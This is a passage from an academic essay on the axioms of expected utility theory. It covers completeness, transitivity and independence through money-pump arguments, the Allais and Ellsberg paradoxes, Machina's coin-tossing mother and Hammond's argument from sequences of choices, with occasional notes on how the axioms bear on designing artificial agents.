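The designer can supply one by weighting the two people. With equal weights the totals are 4, 3 and 2, and (1, 2) ranks second. If Bob counts three times as much as Alice, the totals are 6, 7 and 2, and (1, 2) ranks first. The axiom allows either weighting but rules out declining to choose one.

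### Differences too small to notice

R. Duncan Luce gave another kind of counterexample in a 1956 paper on what he called semiorders. He imagined 401 cups of coffee, the first with one cube of sugar and each later cup with a hundredth of a cube more than the one before, up to five cubes. A drinker who prefers one cube to five cannot taste the difference between neighbouring cups, and so is indifferent between them. If indifference were transitive, the drinker would also be indifferent between the first cup and the last.

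In the simplest model of such a person, every option has a value u, and the person prefers p to q exactly when u(p) exceeds u(q) by more than some threshold. If the threshold is 1 and three cups have the values 0, 0.6 and 1.2, the drinker prefers the third cup to the first but has no preference between the second cup and either of the others. Strict preference is therefore transitive here, but negative transitivity fails.

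A semiorder nevertheless comes closer to a ranking than dominance does. If p ≻ q ≻ r, the value of p exceeds that of r by more than two thresholds, so any fourth option is more than one threshold below p or more than one above r. It is therefore worse than p or better than r. Negative transitivity requires this whenever p ≻ r, but a semiorder guarantees it only when there is also some q with p ≻ q ≻ r. Dominance does not guarantee it even then. For example, (3, 3) ≻ (2, 2) ≻ (1, 1), but (0, 10) is not comparable with any of them.

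An indirect test can sometimes separate options that seem identical side by side. Gustafsson considers cups with one, two and three lumps of sugar, where the drinker can taste only the difference between one and three. The drinker can tell the one-lump and two-lump cups apart by comparing each with the three-lump cup, since only the one-lump cup tastes different from it. The drinker could then rank them, but someone who cares only about the taste of the cup they drink may see no reason to. For a machine, the problem is often smaller, since a designer can specify a value that varies with the amount of sugar and drop the threshold. Luce's case then counts against negative transitivity much more as a description of tasters than as a standard for preferences that a designer has thought through.

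### Evidence of cycles in people's choices

The experiments on human intransitivity mostly look for cycles. In the 1969 study from which the college applicants come, Tversky also used five gambles, with these chances of winning and prizes:

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average payout |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
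| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

He showed the chances as sectors of a disc, without numbers, so that neighbouring gambles looked almost equally likely to pay. He expected people to compare neighbours by their prizes, choosing a over b, b over c, and so on, but to notice the difference in chances between a and e and choose e. He tested eight students, chosen from 18 in a preliminary session because they showed signs of this pattern, and showed each of them every pair 20 times. Most of the eight behaved broadly as he had predicted.

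Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober, in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), dispute what such data show. People don't always make the same choice when they see a pair again, so researchers usually count a cycle when a person's majority choices form one. But majority choices can form a cycle even if the person has a transitive ranking on every occasion. Suppose someone ranks three options, from best to worst, A, B, C a third of the time, B, C, A another third, and C, A, B the rest. This person chooses A over B, B over C and C over A two times in three each.

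Their alternative is to ask whether any mixture of transitive rankings could have produced the choices. If one could, then for every three options

P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1.

The person with the varying ranking just passes, with a score of 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1. Someone who chooses A over B and B over C 90 percent of the time, but A over C only 10 percent of the time, scores 1.7, which no mixture of rankings can produce. Regenwetter and his co-authors re-examined Tversky's data and more than 20 other studies of people or animals, and found many of the results consistent with transitive preferences.

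This weakens the case that people have cyclic preferences, but it allows their preferences to change from one occasion to the next. It also leaves negative transitivity largely untested, because the experimenters made people choose one option from each pair. We cannot tell from a forced choice whether the person was indifferent, had a gap in their preferences or could not tell the options apart.

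### Money pumps against cycles

The best-known argument that cyclic preferences are irrational is the money pump. In Gustafsson's version, set in 1955, a dean has three contracts: a full professorship at $5,000 (A), an associate professorship at $5,500 (B) and an assistant professorship at $6,000 (C). A candidate prefers the more prestigious post when the salaries are close and the better salary when they are far apart, so A ≻ B, B ≻ C and C ≻ A. She starts with contract A. She pays the dean $20 to swap A for C, another $20 to swap C for B, and another $20 to swap B for A. She then has her original contract back and is $60 poorer.

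The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives a similar example with pennies and notes a serious flaw in this form of the argument. The candidate loses money only if she treats each offer as though it were the last. Suppose she knows all three offers in advance and only the final swap costs anything. If she ever held B, she would pay to swap it for A. Accepting B in exchange for C therefore means ending up with A minus the fee, and she prefers C to that. So she swaps A for C, refuses the next offer and pays nothing.

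Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, defend a pump that works on people who think ahead. In the upfront version that Gustafsson gives in his book, the candidate again starts with A, and each offer ends the dealings if she accepts it:

1. pay $20 and keep A;
2. otherwise, swap A for B;
3. otherwise, swap A for C.

At the third offer she would take C. So at the second offer she is choosing between B and C, and she would take B. The first offer is therefore a choice between A minus $20 and B. If she would pay more than $20 to have A rather than B, she pays the $20, although she could have kept A for nothing by refusing every offer.

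The conclusion that her preferences are irrational rests on six premises.

1. Strict preference has a margin. If she prefers A to B, some fee is small enough that she still prefers A minus the fee to B.
2. She works backwards from her later choices, and trusts herself to choose rationally as long as she has not already made an irrational choice.
3. Only the options still open to her bear on what it is rational for her to choose. Gustafsson calls this decision-tree separability.
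4. It is irrational to pay knowingly for something one could have kept for free.
5. The sequence of offers is possible.
6. If some preferences would force a person into irrationality in any possible situation, they are irrational in every situation, including the lives of people who never meet such a dean.

Earlier money pumps for people with foresight needed a stronger form of the second premise, on which the candidate would keep trusting her own rationality even after an irrational choice. The upfront version doesn't need this because the predicted choice at each stage ends the dealings.

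She might object that "A minus $20, when I could have had A for free" is a worse outcome than "A minus $20", and bad enough that she prefers B. Gustafsson replies that if any difference in circumstances could make an outcome count as new, no sequence of choices would violate any axiom. He distinguishes two outcomes only where a person can rationally care about the difference, and he argues that she can't rationally care about this one.

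Another way out is to refuse any offer that could lead to a result she would never pick from the whole list. She would never pick A minus $20 from a list that includes A, so she turns down the first offer. But if her preferences stay the same, she will then take B, which she likes less than what she has just refused.

A "resolute" candidate plans to refuse all three offers and keeps to the plan. At the third offer she therefore turns down C for A, although she prefers C. Gustafsson considers it irrational to choose against a preference that already takes account of everything one cares about. If she instead revises her preferences so that she wants to follow the plan, she avoids the loss, but only by giving up the cycle. Gustafsson counts this as a success because his argument is against cyclic preferences.

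Gustafsson also has a version without trading, in which a person with cyclic preferences cannot settle on one of three options because they always prefer another. Levy, in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*, objects that this assumes preferences between pairs carry over to a choice from all three. Someone could prefer C to A when only those two are available and still easily choose A when B is available too. The upfront pump doesn't depend on that assumption, because each of its steps comes down to a choice between two results. I think it is the stronger argument, and its most contestable premise is separability.

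### Money pumps against ties and gaps

A ban on cycles is weaker than negative transitivity. Mongin (2012), in *The Extended Money Pump Argument*, stresses that the classic pump does not cover intransitive preferences without a cycle. These include the pattern that negative transitivity most directly forbids, in which A ≻ B and C is tied with both. The upfront pump fails here. At the third offer the agent is indifferent between A and C, so by refusing every offer it risks nothing worse than an option tied with A, and it has no reason to pay.

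Gustafsson has two ways to turn this pattern into a cycle, one of which uses small losses. Since A ≻ B, some slightly worse version of A, called A−, is still better than B. Since C is tied with A, C should be better than A−, and so some slightly worse version of C, called C−, should also be better than A−. Since B is tied with C, B should be better than C−. This gives A− ≻ B ≻ C− ≻ A−, so the upfront pump applies.

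The argument assumes that if someone is indifferent between two options, making one any worse will lead them to prefer the other. Gustafsson admits that this is a special case of transitivity. Someone may be indifferent between free trips to Austin and Boston, and remain so even if the trip to Boston costs a dollar. Gustafsson answers that such indifference behaves like a preferential gap, so his argument against gaps applies to it.

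His other method uses gambles on three events, exactly one of which will happen:

| Gamble | Event 1 | Event 2 | Event 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| G₁ | A | B | C |
| G₂ | B | C | A |
| G₃ | C | A | B |

In event 1, G₁ yields A and G₂ yields B, which is worse. The two gambles tie in the other two events. So G₁ ≻ G₂, by the principle that a gamble is better if it is never worse and sometimes better. The same reasoning gives G₂ ≻ G₃ and G₃ ≻ G₁, so the three preferences form a cycle.

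This avoids assuming that losses break ties, but it relies on the dominance principle, which Gustafsson concedes may assume part of the independence axiom. The argument also fits awkwardly with Pitis's lotteries. If the three events are equally likely, all three gambles give A, B and C a probability of one third each, so in his notation they are a single lottery. The dominance principle would then require the agent to prefer that lottery to itself. Anyone who accepts both the principle and the notation must therefore give up the intransitive preferences even without any trading.

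Both methods assume completeness. In *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy* Gustafsson himself argues that the money pump for transitivity fails if rational preferences may be incomplete. Much therefore depends on his separate pump for completeness, which we can run on the owner of the Fabergé egg. The owner has a gap between the egg and the album, and a loss of a dollar or two on either side does not close it. A dealer makes four offers, each of which ends the dealings if the owner accepts:

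1. pay $1 and keep the egg;
2. otherwise, pay $2 and keep the egg;
3. otherwise, swap the egg for the album;
4. otherwise, swap the egg for the album and pay $1.

The owner might accept or refuse the fourth offer. Refusing the third might therefore lead to the album minus $1, which is worse than the album, and cannot lead to anything the owner prefers to the album. So a cautious owner accepts the third offer. The second offer is then a choice between the egg minus $2 and the album, and the owner might choose either. Refusing the first offer might therefore lead to the egg minus $2, and cannot lead to anything the owner prefers to the egg minus $1. So the cautious owner pays $1 at the start, even though the owner could have kept the egg for free.

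This argument needs most of the premises of the upfront pump and two more. First, the gap must survive small losses on both sides. Gustafsson holds that a gap by definition survives a loss on at least one side, and argues that whatever makes the comparison perplexing should work the same way on both sides. Second, the owner must be cautious in the way described, which Gustafsson derives from a simpler case. Suppose the owner can keep the egg or move on to a choice between the album and the egg minus $1.

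1. Moving on and then taking the egg minus $1 is an irrational sequence, because the owner could have kept the egg.
2. If a sequence is irrational, and the beliefs and preferences behind it are not, some choice within it is irrational.
3. By separability, it isn't the later choice, because at that point the owner has no preference between the two remaining options.
4. So it is the earlier choice.
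5. Whether the earlier choice is rational cannot depend on what the owner in fact does later, so moving on is irrational even if the owner goes on to take the album.

Thornley rejects the third step. He proposes that an agent with gaps should never choose an option strictly worse than one it has already turned down. Under this rule, an owner who has refused to pay $1 will refuse to pay $2, and one who has refused the album will not take the album minus $1. The owner ends up with the egg or the album and pays nothing. Thornley argues that the rule protects the agent from every money pump for completeness. It also never requires the agent to act against a strict preference, provided strict preferences are transitive and the agent knows the offers and can predict its later choices.

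In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, Gustafsson answered a proposal of this kind. He grants that agents could remember what they turned down, but argues that the memory gives them no reason to act on it. Once the egg without a fee is no longer available, the egg minus $1 is not worse than any remaining option, and the earlier option is a sunk cost.

An owner who always refuses the egg minus $2 after refusing the egg minus $1 is following a rule that only selects between options the owner's preferences leave open. In Pitis's framework, this rule is a policy with memory, which he allows. We could instead say that the owner has come to prefer the album to the egg minus $2, so that the gap has closed. But that change in preferences would conflict with Markov preference unless the owner's state included a record of the offers refused.

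Gustafsson asks what rationality requires, while Thornley asks whether we should expect advanced artificial agents to have complete preferences. If an agent can avoid every such loss with a simple rule, the threat of loss gives its designers little reason to remove the gaps in its preferences. Gustafsson's argument depends on separability rather than on that threat, so someone who thinks a forgone option can be a reason to reject a later one need not accept the argument.

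### Preferences without completeness

An agent with incomplete preferences can still satisfy a version of expected utility theory. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* includes completeness among its axioms, but it distinguishes indifference, such as between an apple and a banana, from having no preference at all, as is the case for some people with justice and mercy. It also notes that Robert Aumann developed axioms without completeness in 1962.

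Aumann showed that, with finitely many basic outcomes and suitable forms of the other axioms, there is still a utility function u such that p ≻ q implies that p has the higher expected u, though the converse need not hold. For the household robot, Alice's value plus Bob's value is such a function. It gives 4 to (3, 1) and 2 to (2, 0), and the robot prefers (3, 1). But it also gives 3 to (1, 2), which ranks it between the other two, although the robot has no preference between (1, 2) and either of them. A robot that maximised this sum would never choose an outcome it considers worse than another on offer. But we could not recover its preferences from the sum, and Alice's value plus twice Bob's would work equally well.

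Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok (2004), in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, represent preferences that may be incomplete with a set of utility functions. They take weak preference as primitive and keep transitivity, independence and a form of continuity. Lottery p is then at least as good as lottery q exactly when every function in the set gives p at least as high an expected value. If the functions disagree about which lottery is better, the agent has a preference gap, meaning that neither lottery is at least as good as the other. If preferences are complete, all the functions rank lotteries the same way, so one is enough.

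The robot's set contains two functions, Alice's value and Bob's. A coin toss between (3, 1) and (1, 2) is worth 2 to Alice and 1.5 to Bob on average. That makes it better than (2, 0), which is worth the same to Alice and less to Bob, even though (1, 2) is not comparable with (2, 0). So the robot can prefer one gamble to another even when it cannot compare all of their outcomes.

A set of utilities gives less guidance than a single one. If the robot is offered (3, 1), (1, 2) and (2, 0), it can rule out (2, 0), but it needs something besides its preferences to choose between the other two. Pitis's derivation of a reward also doesn't work here without changes, because it starts with one utility function for all prospects.

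### Prospects that start in different states

Completeness is a more demanding requirement for preferences over prospects than for preferences over careers or contracts. A student who cannot compare music with law still has to choose between them, but a walker on the low path never has to choose whether to start on the high path. Negative transitivity requires the walker to make the comparison anyway. Suppose the walker slightly prefers staying on the high path forever to dropping to the low path after a thousand steps. By the contrapositive of negative transitivity, starting on the low path must then be worse than staying on the high path forever or better than dropping after a thousand steps. Any strict preference between two prospects in one state, however weak, therefore requires the agent to rank every prospect in every other state against at least one of them.

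Gustafsson replies to a similar worry about the number of comparisons that completeness doesn't require a stored opinion on every pair. An agent needs only a disposition to reach a ranking if it compares the options, just as a calculator needs only a procedure for working out sums, not a list of them. The main difficulty is checking the agent's procedure. A designer can check it for prospects in one state against choices that the agent will actually face, but no choice within the process provides a check when the starting states differ.

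For the same reason, nobody inside the process can run a money pump on such a gap. A money pump assumes that its sequence of offers is possible, but here the dealer would have to offer a walker on the low path a start on the high path, which the process doesn't allow. The cliff walk also has no money, or any other means of imposing a small loss while leaving the rest of a prospect unchanged.

Gustafsson deals with a related problem about preferences that no choice can test. Someone prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, visiting Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home, because staying home when one could go mountaineering would be cowardly. If "home, when the only alternative is Rome" counts as a separate outcome, nobody can offer a choice between it and mountaineering. Gustafsson solves this by redescribing the outcome as "home, without being a coward", which one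 could offer as an alternative to mountaineering. A new description does not help the walker, because no action leads back up the cliff.

Pitis's imaginary state before the process begins provides the missing choice. Gustafsson's premises require only a possible situation, so a dealer could in principle sell starting positions in that state. This would extend the money pump to gaps between states, but only for someone who accepts both the imaginary choice and separability.

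A gap between states can also affect the agent's actual choices. In the earlier example of an action that leads to state X or state Y with equal probability, policy Π had the higher average on the original scale at Y, and policy Ω had the higher average on the doubled scale. An agent whose set of utilities includes both scales has no preference between the two policies before it acts, even though it has a complete ranking of them once it reaches X or Y.

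## The independence axiom and the objections to it

The independence axiom concerns gambles that share a branch. Suppose a coin toss decides where the walker on the cliff starts. On tails, the walker starts on the low path (r). On heads, the walker starts and stays on either the high path (p) or the middle path (q), whichever the designer chose beforehand. The designer is choosing between the lotteries ½p + ½r and ½q + ½r, which differ only if the coin lands heads, and then exactly as p and q do. If the designer prefers p to q, the axiom requires them to prefer ½p + ½r to ½q + ½r. The same holds for a biased coin and for any other r.

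In 2023, Pitis described the idea behind independence as the irrelevance of unrealised alternatives. Once a coin has landed heads, what would have happened on tails should make no difference. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* illustrates this with someone who prefers an apple to a banana and can flip one of two coins with the same chance of heads. Both coins yield chocolate on tails, but on heads one yields the apple and the other yields the banana. Whatever the chance of heads, this person should prefer to flip the coin that can yield the apple.

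Independence would be a poor rule for goods consumed together. Someone may prefer jam to mustard in general but prefer mustard with a sausage. But nobody receives both branches of a lottery, so r cannot go well or badly with p in this way. Anyone who rejects the axiom has to explain how r can still affect the preference between p and q.

Pitis declined to argue for the independence axiom in 2019. In 2023 he acknowledged that it is disputed and noted that the standard model of reinforcement learning is more restrictive than his axioms. This second point answers people who already use the standard model, but it gives a designer who is still choosing an objective no reason to accept independence.

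### The strict form, the weak form and ties

Under Pitis's axiom, a strict preference for p over q implies a strict preference for p's mixture with r over q's. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* uses a two-way form with weak preference: p ≽ q exactly when αp + (1−α)r ≽ αq + (1−α)r, for every α strictly between 0 and 1. Since p ≽ q means "not q ≻ p", this is equivalent to requiring that p ≻ q exactly when αp + (1−α)r ≻ αq + (1−α)r. The two-way form therefore includes Pitis's axiom and also requires the mixtures to tie when p ~ q.

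Pitis doesn't need to assume this condition, because it follows from his other axioms together with continuity. Suppose that p ~ q but αp + (1−α)r ≻ αq + (1−α)r, and that r is worse than both p and q.

1. Since q ≻ r, independence gives αq + (1−α)r ≻ r. So the mixture with p is at the top, the mixture with q is in the middle and r is at the bottom.
2. By continuity, we can blend some r into the top lottery and still beat the middle one. For some β strictly between 0 and 1, β[αp + (1−α)r] + (1−β)r ≻ αq + (1−α)r.
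3. Let p⁻ be βp + (1−β)r, a slightly worse version of p. Multiplying out the probabilities turns the left side of step 2 into αp⁻ + (1−α)r.
4. Since p ≻ r, independence gives p ≻ p⁻. Since q ties with p, it follows that q ≻ p⁻.
5. By independence again, αq + (1−α)r ≻ αp⁻ + (1−α)r, which contradicts step 2.

If r is better than both, the same argument works with a slightly improved version of q. If r ties with both, then every mixture of the three lotteries ties with them. This follows from independence and the ordering axioms, without continuity.

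Without continuity, the strict form of independence does not guarantee that mixing preserves indifference. Suppose there are three outcomes x, y and z, where z is a disaster, and an agent prefers whichever lottery has the lower chance of z. If the chances of z are equal, it prefers the lottery with the higher chance of x, except that it is indifferent between all lotteries with no chance of z. This ranking satisfies asymmetry and negative transitivity. It also satisfies strict independence, because mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, preserves any difference in the chance of z and, when z is possible, any difference in the chance of x. Yet the agent is indifferent between x and y, and prefers an even chance of x or z to an even chance of y or z.

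But the agent is indifferent between x and y, and strictly prefers ½x + ½z to ½y + ½z. The ranking violates continuity too. The agent prefers x to ½x + ½z, and ½x + ½z to ½y + ½z. However little of x we mix into ½y + ½z, the mixture has a lower chance of z than ½x + ½z has, so the agent prefers the mixture to ½x + ½z.

In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson also considers a version weaker than either of these. If p ≻ q, it requires only that the mixture with q not be strictly better than the mixture with p, so the mixtures may tie. This version is too weak to yield expected utility together with the other axioms, but it is the easiest to defend.

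### The Allais paradox

The French economist Maurice Allais published the best-known objection to independence in 1953. It involves two choices, one between L₁ and L₂ and one between L₃ and L₄. Gustafsson gives the prizes in dollars:

| Lottery | 1% | 10% | 89% |
|---|---|---|---|
| L₁ | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| L₂ | $0 | $5 million | $1 million |
| L₃ | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |
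| L₄ | $0 | $5 million | $0 |

Many people prefer L₁ to L₂, because they don't want to risk a certain million for the chance of more. They also prefer L₄ to L₃, because they will probably get nothing either way and L₄ has the much larger prize.

The two options in each pair share the same 89 percent branch, which pays a million dollars in one pair and nothing in the other. They differ only in the remaining 11 percent, where one option gives A, a million dollars for certain, and the other gives B, a gamble that pays $5 million with probability 10/11 and otherwise nothing.

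- If A ≻ B, independence requires L₃ ≻ L₄.
- If B ≻ A, independence requires L₂ ≻ L₁.
- If A ~ B, both pairs must tie.

So no preference between A and B fits the popular choices. No utility function u fits them either, because preferring L₁ to L₂ requires 0.11u($1 million) to be greater than 0.10u($5 million) + 0.01u($0), and preferring L₄ to L₃ requires it to be smaller.

If A ~ B, whether the popular choices violate independence depends on the condition on ties. Gustafsson points out that they violate the strict form of independence only if the person also prefers A to B or B to A. Pitis's axioms still rule out the popular choices when A ~ B, because continuity, together with the other axioms, implies the condition on ties.

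Another pair of choices violates the strict form directly. Gustafsson simplifies it from a 1979 example by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. Someone prefers $1 million for certain to an even chance of $3 million, but prefers a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million. The second pair is the first mixed with a one-in-three chance of nothing, yet the preference reverses. Researchers call this the common-ratio effect because the mixing scales down both chances of winning by the same factor. They call Allais's original pattern the common-consequence effect.

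How common these patterns are depends on how the experimenter sets up the choice. Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko (2022), in *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, examined 81 experiments from 29 studies and called the paradox a fragile finding. The paradox tends to appear when the prizes are large and hypothetical, when the middle prize is close to the top one, and when the experimenter presents each lottery as a list of overall probabilities. Some designs tend to produce the opposite pattern. Blavatskyy, Panchenko and Ortmann (2025), in *How common is the common-ratio effect?*, re-examined 39 articles with 143 designs and 14,909 observations, and found that experimental design also systematically affects the common-ratio effect.

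A list of overall probabilities hides the shared branch, while a lottery in stages displays it. If people reverse their preferences less often when they can see the branch, some of them may have overlooked the structure of the problem and might correct their choices on reflection. But displaying the stages could also have distracted people from a feature of the whole lottery that they care about, so the result about presentation doesn't settle which answer is the mistake.

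The usual explanation of the paradox is that people overvalue certainty. Stecher and co-authors (2020) propose instead that people are averse to receiving nothing. They report that their laboratory experiments support this "zero effect" and that the evidence for a special appeal of certainty is weak to nonexistent. A very low utility for receiving nothing would not be enough to explain the paradox, because L₂ raises the chance of nothing from 0 to 1 percent, L₄ raises it from 89 to 90 percent, and expected utility counts both increases equally. The aversion has to be to introducing a chance of receiving nothing where there was none.

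Gustafsson counts Daniel Ellsberg's paradox as the other most prominent objection. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 black or yellow balls in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather win $100 for drawing red than for drawing black, but would rather win it for drawing "black or yellow" than for drawing "red or yellow". Yellow is the shared branch, since the two bets in each pair pay the same if a yellow ball is drawn.

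Pitis's lotteries give every branch a definite probability. If black has probability b, red is a better bet than black only if b is below one third, and "black or yellow" is a better bet than "red or yellow" only if b is above one third. So anyone who assigns a value to b and prefers a higher chance of the same prize can't have both preferences, whether or not they accept independence. Ellsberg's case is an objection to describing the urn with definite probabilities.

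### The mother who tosses a coin

Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, gave an example that is much harder to dismiss as a mistake. A mother has one indivisible treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She is indifferent between giving it to Abigail (a) and giving it to Benjamin (b), but would rather toss a coin than do either.

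Let m be the coin toss, ½a + ½b. The mother's preferences are m ≻ a and m ≻ b.

1. Since m ≻ b, independence lets us mix both sides evenly with a, which gives ½a + ½m ≻ ½a + ½b. The right side is m.
2. Since m ≻ a, we can mix both sides evenly with m, which gives m ≻ ½a + ½m.
3. By transitivity m ≻ m, which asymmetry forbids.

The same argument works for any weights, and reversing it shows that a mixture of two tied lotteries can't be worse than they are. If p ≻ q, independence gives p ≻ αp + (1−α)q for any α below 1, because replacing part of p with something worse makes it worse. So under independence, randomising can break a tie, but a mixture is never better than its best component.

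A standard reply is that the example describes the outcomes too coarsely. The mother cares about fairness as well as who gets the treat, so "Abigail gets the treat after a fair toss" and "Abigail gets the treat because her mother picked her" are different outcomes for her. The coin toss is then a lottery over the two fair outcomes, and a and b are the two unfair ones. Since a and b are no longer components of the toss, independence allows her to prefer the toss to both. *Consequentialism in dynamic games* discusses a similar move in game theory, where a player cares about what an opponent would have done at points the game never reached. If we include those unperformed actions in the consequences, the player cares only about consequences.

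Redescription raises two problems. First, the axioms require preferences over every lottery, so the mother must now rank a lottery that yields "Abigail gets the treat after a fair toss" for certain, although certainty leaves no room for a toss. Second, redescription needs a limit, as it did with cyclic preferences, or no choice could violate independence. The mother's case stays within Gustafsson's limit, because she can rationally care about fairness.

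Allais's case is less clear. We could say that winning nothing after passing up a certain million is worse than winning nothing in an ordinary bad draw, because of the regret. If the million has utility 1, the ordinary nothing 0, and the $5 million 1.2, then L₄ beats L₃ by 0.12 to 0.11. For L₁ to beat L₂ as well, 1 must exceed 0.12 + 0.89 + 0.01v, where v is the utility of the regretted nothing. So v must be below −1, which means the regret must lower utility by more than the million raises it. Regret therefore makes these preferences consistent only for someone who really would feel it that strongly.

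Pitis's choice of objects offers a way to accommodate the mother that needs no new outcomes. If tossing the coin is an action in the decision process, then "start here and toss the coin" is a prospect in its own right. Independence governs lotteries over prospects and doesn't apply to the chance events inside one. The four axioms therefore let this prospect have a higher utility than "give the treat to Abigail" and "give the treat to Benjamin". They rule out the mother's preference only where the toss is a lottery over those two prospects. (Whether it is one when the mother follows a policy that picks a child at random is a separate question.)

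### The argument from sequences of choices

The main positive argument for independence starts from how an agent behaves when it makes several choices in a row. Hammond (1988), in *Consequentialist foundations for expected utility*, considered behaviour in decision trees, diagrams that branch at the agent's choices and at chance events. We can set out the argument with these premises:

- *Unrestricted domain.* The agent has some way of behaving in every tree that we could construct from the available consequences.
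- *Consistency in subtrees.* At any point inside a tree, the agent behaves as it would if what remains were the whole tree.
- *Consequentialism.* What the agent chooses depends only on which consequences, with which probabilities, the tree makes available. The shape of the tree makes no difference.

Hammond derives independence by comparing two decision trees. In the first, the agent gets to choose between p and q with probability α, and otherwise receives r. In the second, the agent chooses immediately between αp + (1−α)r and αq + (1−α)r. Suppose the agent picks only p when it has a simple choice between p and q. By consistency in subtrees, it also picks p if it reaches that choice in the first tree. By consequentialism, it must then pick αp + (1−α)r in the second tree, because both trees make the same two lotteries available. Its preference between p and q therefore carries over to the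 mixtures. Hammond also derives an ordering of preferences from these premises. If behaviour is continuous as well, the agent must maximise expected utility.

Machina objects to the idea that an agent partway through a decision tree should treat the rest of the tree as if it were the whole. He calls this idea "consequentialism", although it is closer to Hammond's consistency in subtrees. On Machina's view, an agent that violates independence cares about risks it has run, even when they came to nothing. The fact that such a risk is over doesn't make it irrelevant to what the agent should do next.

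In Machina's example, a mother tosses a coin to decide whether Abigail or Benjamin gets a treat. Suppose the coin favours Abigail. Benjamin points out that his mother prefers a toss to simply giving Abigail the treat, so she should toss again. If she evaluates the rest of the decision tree as though it were the whole tree, he is right, and he will be right after every toss he loses. The mother answers that Benjamin has had his chance, and gives Abigail the treat. She keeps to her plan because she takes account of the branch where Benjamin would have won, even though the toss has ruled it out.

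Markov preference excludes this kind of memory unless the state records it. For the mother, the state can easily include "already tossed". Adding the record is harder when an agent cares about a risk it ran, as with the hiker who might have fallen into the gully. The agent may need to know what it would have done had things gone badly, and a history of realised states and actions doesn't contain that. Pitis builds his internal states from histories, so they would leave it out too.

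Machina's agents may also end up closer to expected utility than they first seem. Border and Segal (1994), in *Dynamic Consistency Implies Approximately Expected Utility Preferences*, accept his definition of dynamic consistency and consider differentiable preferences, which are roughly those that respond smoothly to changes in probability. After an event of low probability, such preferences come arbitrarily close to those of an expected utility maximiser, because a choice made after an unlikely event can shift only a small part of the original lottery's probability, and a smooth function is almost linear over small changes. An agent in a long random process soon reaches situations that were very unlikely at the start, so its later choices will nearly satisfy independence. But the utility function that approximates its preferences can still depend on the original lottery, so the past can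 still affect its choices.

#### Money pumps

Gustafsson's arguments add a financial loss to this reasoning. Take the person who prefers a certain million to an even chance of $3 million, but prefers a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million. She holds a ticket. With probability two thirds an event E occurs and the ticket becomes an even chance of $3 million. Otherwise it pays nothing. A dealer makes her two offers:

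1. pay $1 now and keep the ticket, with no further dealings;
2. otherwise, if E occurs, swap the even chance of $3 million for a certain million.

She would accept the swap after E, so if she refuses to pay, she faces a two-in-three chance of $1 million. She likes that less than a one-in-three chance of $3 million minus a dollar, so she pays the dollar, although she could have kept the ticket without paying by refusing both offers.

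This argument has the same six premises as the upfront pump against cycles, including separability, the premise that only the options still open matter. It needs neither completeness nor transitivity. But it works only against reversals, so it establishes only the weakest of the three forms of the axiom.

Pitis's strict form also forbids A ≻ B when the mixtures with C tie. For this case, Gustafsson replaces A with A⁻, which is slightly worse than A but still better than B. He assumes that a loss on one branch makes the whole lottery worse, so the mixture with A is better than the mixture with A⁻. Since the mixture with B ties with the mixture with A, it is also better than the mixture with A⁻. This reverses the preference for A⁻ over B, so the money pump applies. This version of the argument requires completeness, transitivity and the assumption about losses, which is a special case of strict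 independence. Gustafsson thinks that even risk-averse people should accept the assumption about losses.

The original Allais choices need a different money pump, because they involve two different shared branches. Suppose the agent would pay more than $2 to swap L₂ for L₁, and more than $2 to swap L₃ for L₄. A coin toss will give the agent L₃ on heads and L₂ on tails. The dealer promises to make no further offers if the agent pays $1. If the agent refuses, the dealer waits for the coin to land, then offers for $2 to replace L₃ with L₄ on heads, or L₂ with L₁ on tails.

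The agent would accept either swap, so refusing to pay at the start leads to an even chance of L₄ or L₁, minus $2. An even chance of L₄ or L₁ gives the same probabilities as an even chance of L₃ or L₂: 50 percent for $1 million, 5 percent for $5 million and 45 percent for nothing. The agent is therefore choosing between losing $1 and losing $2 on the same chances, so it pays $1, although it could have had those chances without paying anything by refusing every offer.

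Besides the six premises, this pump requires the assumption that when two gambles offer the same prizes with the same probabilities, the one with the smaller fee is better. This assumption is modest, and Gustafsson notes that the philosopher Lara Buchak, who defends Allais's choices, accepts a stronger principle.

#### How far the argument reaches

The money-pump arguments rely on separability, which plays the same role as consistency in subtrees in Hammond's proof. Machina's reply therefore works against all of these arguments. An agent that still takes into account the branches it can no longer reach can refuse the swap and keep its ticket without paying.

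Gustafsson considers several ways an agent might stick to its plan, including making it impossible to depart from the plan. He replies that people who adopt a plan can still break it, and that binding oneself would be an additional option at the start, which the original sequence of offers doesn't include. This reply is persuasive for people but much less so for machines, because a designer can select a whole policy in advance and build an agent that executes it. The designer then makes one choice, between complete lotteries, and never faces the later offer. The designer still needs a reason to rank those lotteries in accordance with independence, but the threat of a money pump no longer provides one.

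Another way is to care about keeping to the plan for its own sake, and to count this as part of the outcomes. Gustafsson answers that once the reasons for adopting a plan have lapsed, having adopted it is no reason to continue. He concedes that this restriction on what people may care about goes beyond purely formal decision theory.

*Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) turns this into a dilemma about why the agent dislikes risk. If the agent's attitudes to prospects are part of what it ultimately wants, the argument from sequences cannot show that its behaviour is irrational, because an agent that ends up with less money may not be worse off by its own standards. If the attitudes matter only because of the outcomes that prospects lead to, the paper holds that the argument also fails.

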